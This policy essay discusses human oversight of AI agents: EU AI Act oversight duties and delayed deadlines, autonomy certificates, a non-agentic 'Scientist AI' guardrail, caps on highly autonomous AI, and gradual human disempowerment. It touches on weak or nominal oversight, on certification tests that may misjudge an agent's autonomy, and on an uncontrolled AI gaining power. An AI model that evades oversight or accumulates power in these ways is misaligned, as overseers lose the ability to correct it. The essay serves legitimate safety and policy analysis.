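Rules can create demand for oversight where customers have little reason to ask for it. The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and assisting in surgery. A bank that wants to automate its lending will then have to ask suppliers for oversight features, whether or not its staff want them.

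These duties have not started yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The stand-alone systems were originally due to comply in August 2026.

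Under the oversight rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so the rule does not ban autonomous agents. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

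The rule requires more than a stop button, but supervisors may still have control in name only. Companies must help supervisors remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it. The word "effectively" in the rule is promising because regulators could interpret it as requiring evidence that supervisors catch errors, for example from tests with planted mistakes. If regulators accept a training certificate and a screen with an override button, companies will have little reason to do more.

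The Act also classifies systems mainly by how people use them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that edits a company's website generally is not, even if it works autonomously. This focuses the Act on decisions that affect people's lives but leaves out many of the fastest-spreading agents. Where the Act applies, it should make lawsuits easier to win. Under the product liability rules, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

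### Procurement and autonomy certificates

Large buyers could demand effective oversight before these rules begin. A national health service could refuse to buy any agent without searchable logs, a stop control that works from outside the agent, and a trial in which health service staff had to find planted errors. A developer that wanted the contract would have to build these features, and might then sell them to everyone else because maintaining two versions costs more than maintaining one. Smaller customers rarely have this bargaining power. Purchasing departments could also turn the requirements into a checklist, which would let a supplier tick "human approval" without showing that reviewers ever reject the agent's actions.

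Buyers and insurers would also need a way to verify what a supplier tells them. Feng and colleagues suggest that their autonomy certificates could come from a government body, a non-profit organisation or a company. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher.
2. The certifier tests the agent privately, at first without any help from a user.
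3. If the agent fails to reach a set score, a tester gives it a little more help in each round until it does. The least help it needs indicates its level of autonomy.
4. The certificate covers that agent with its particular model, instructions, tools and working environment. If any of these change, the developer has to renew it.

A certificate could help an insurer offer a lower premium for an agent that always consults its user about risky actions. However, the test in the third step may not distinguish an agent designed to ask for approval from one that needs help because it isn't good enough to finish alone. Only the first would stay at the same level after the developer installed a better model. Requiring renewal would catch the change, but frequent updates could create a lot of work for a certifier.

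A low level of autonomy also does not guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. Users can change how much they approve, so a certificate would have to cover the most autonomous setting available. A separate certificate for overseeability, based on how often supervisors catch and correct errors, would help an insurer estimate its losses more accurately, but would be more expensive to produce.

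### Building AI without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose changing the technology itself by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not pursue goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system could report how likely each answer is to be correct. People could use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

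The guardrail could appeal to customers because they would keep their agents and spend less time watching them. But somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose that pausing an action for a check costs $20 and always prevents the failure. A user who counts only the $500 she could lose herself would want a pause when the chance of failure is above 4 per cent ($20 divided by $500). If she also counted the $2,000 that others could lose, she would want one above 0.8 per cent ($20 divided by $2,500). If customers set the threshold, the guardrail would let through many actions that are too risky once other people's losses are counted.

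Critics often object, as in the tool-versus-agent debate, that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by connecting its answers to software that acts on them. The design is still worthwhile if it gives people reliable predictions from a system with no aims of its own, but it would need rules about who may run it and what they may connect to it. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI could match the best agents on the work that customers pay for.

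In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes using policy to stop developers from building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, which he considers the most dangerous combination. He favours tool AI that lacks at least one of these properties, such as a brilliant but narrow system for designing proteins, or a broadly knowledgeable assistant that does not act alone. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which would make companies responsible for harm even if they had been careful. Other systems would receive lighter treatment.

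Aguirre's liability proposal would address the $2,000 problem directly and give developers a financial reason to choose tools. His caps are more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that restrictions on who can build powerful AI are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few organisations. They would rather make society better able to withstand failures. Another objection is that a country that obeys the caps could fall behind one that ignores them. Aguirre answers that no country gains from building an AI it cannot control, because the AI would end up with the power. That would persuade only governments that expect to lose control. A government that trusts its engineers will see an advantage in going first, so the caps depend on countries agreeing about the danger and being able to check on one another.

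### If people gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) questions whether people's wishes will keep the influence they have now. It argues that businesses and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions will need people less and have weaker reasons to do what they want. This could happen without an AI rebelling or a company acting maliciously. Each decision to hand over a task could be sensible for the person or company making it, but the combined effect could be to leave people with less say over their future.

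This matters for the hopeful argument because customers can influence products only if they have money to spend, and most people earn it by working. If agents replaced much of that work, households might account for a shrinking share of sales, and developers would focus more on the companies and governments that still had money. Those buyers might not want human control at all. Companies could also lose the people who understand the work well enough to take it back from agents, as Catalini and colleagues expect.

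One reply is that people could own shares in the companies that profit from AI, or receive payments from the state, and keep spending as before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes often treat those citizens worse, as in some countries that live off oil. But Norway earned large sums from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests securing people's income and voting power while governments still depend on them.

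Another reply is that loyal AI agents could give ordinary people more power. An agent might read a contract, compare politicians' promises with their records or negotiate with a bank for its user. This would help a great deal if everyone had an agent of similar quality, but less if companies and governments had much better ones. People would also still face pressure to let their agents decide more, because someone who insisted on approving every move could lose to someone who did not.

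People might also notice the change and reverse it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would leave time to respond. So far, people who use coding agents still make most of the planning decisions, which fits a slow change. But no one has measured whether AI is reducing people's influence over companies and governments, and Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start tracking it. Useful early measures would include the share of national income that goes to workers and how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.
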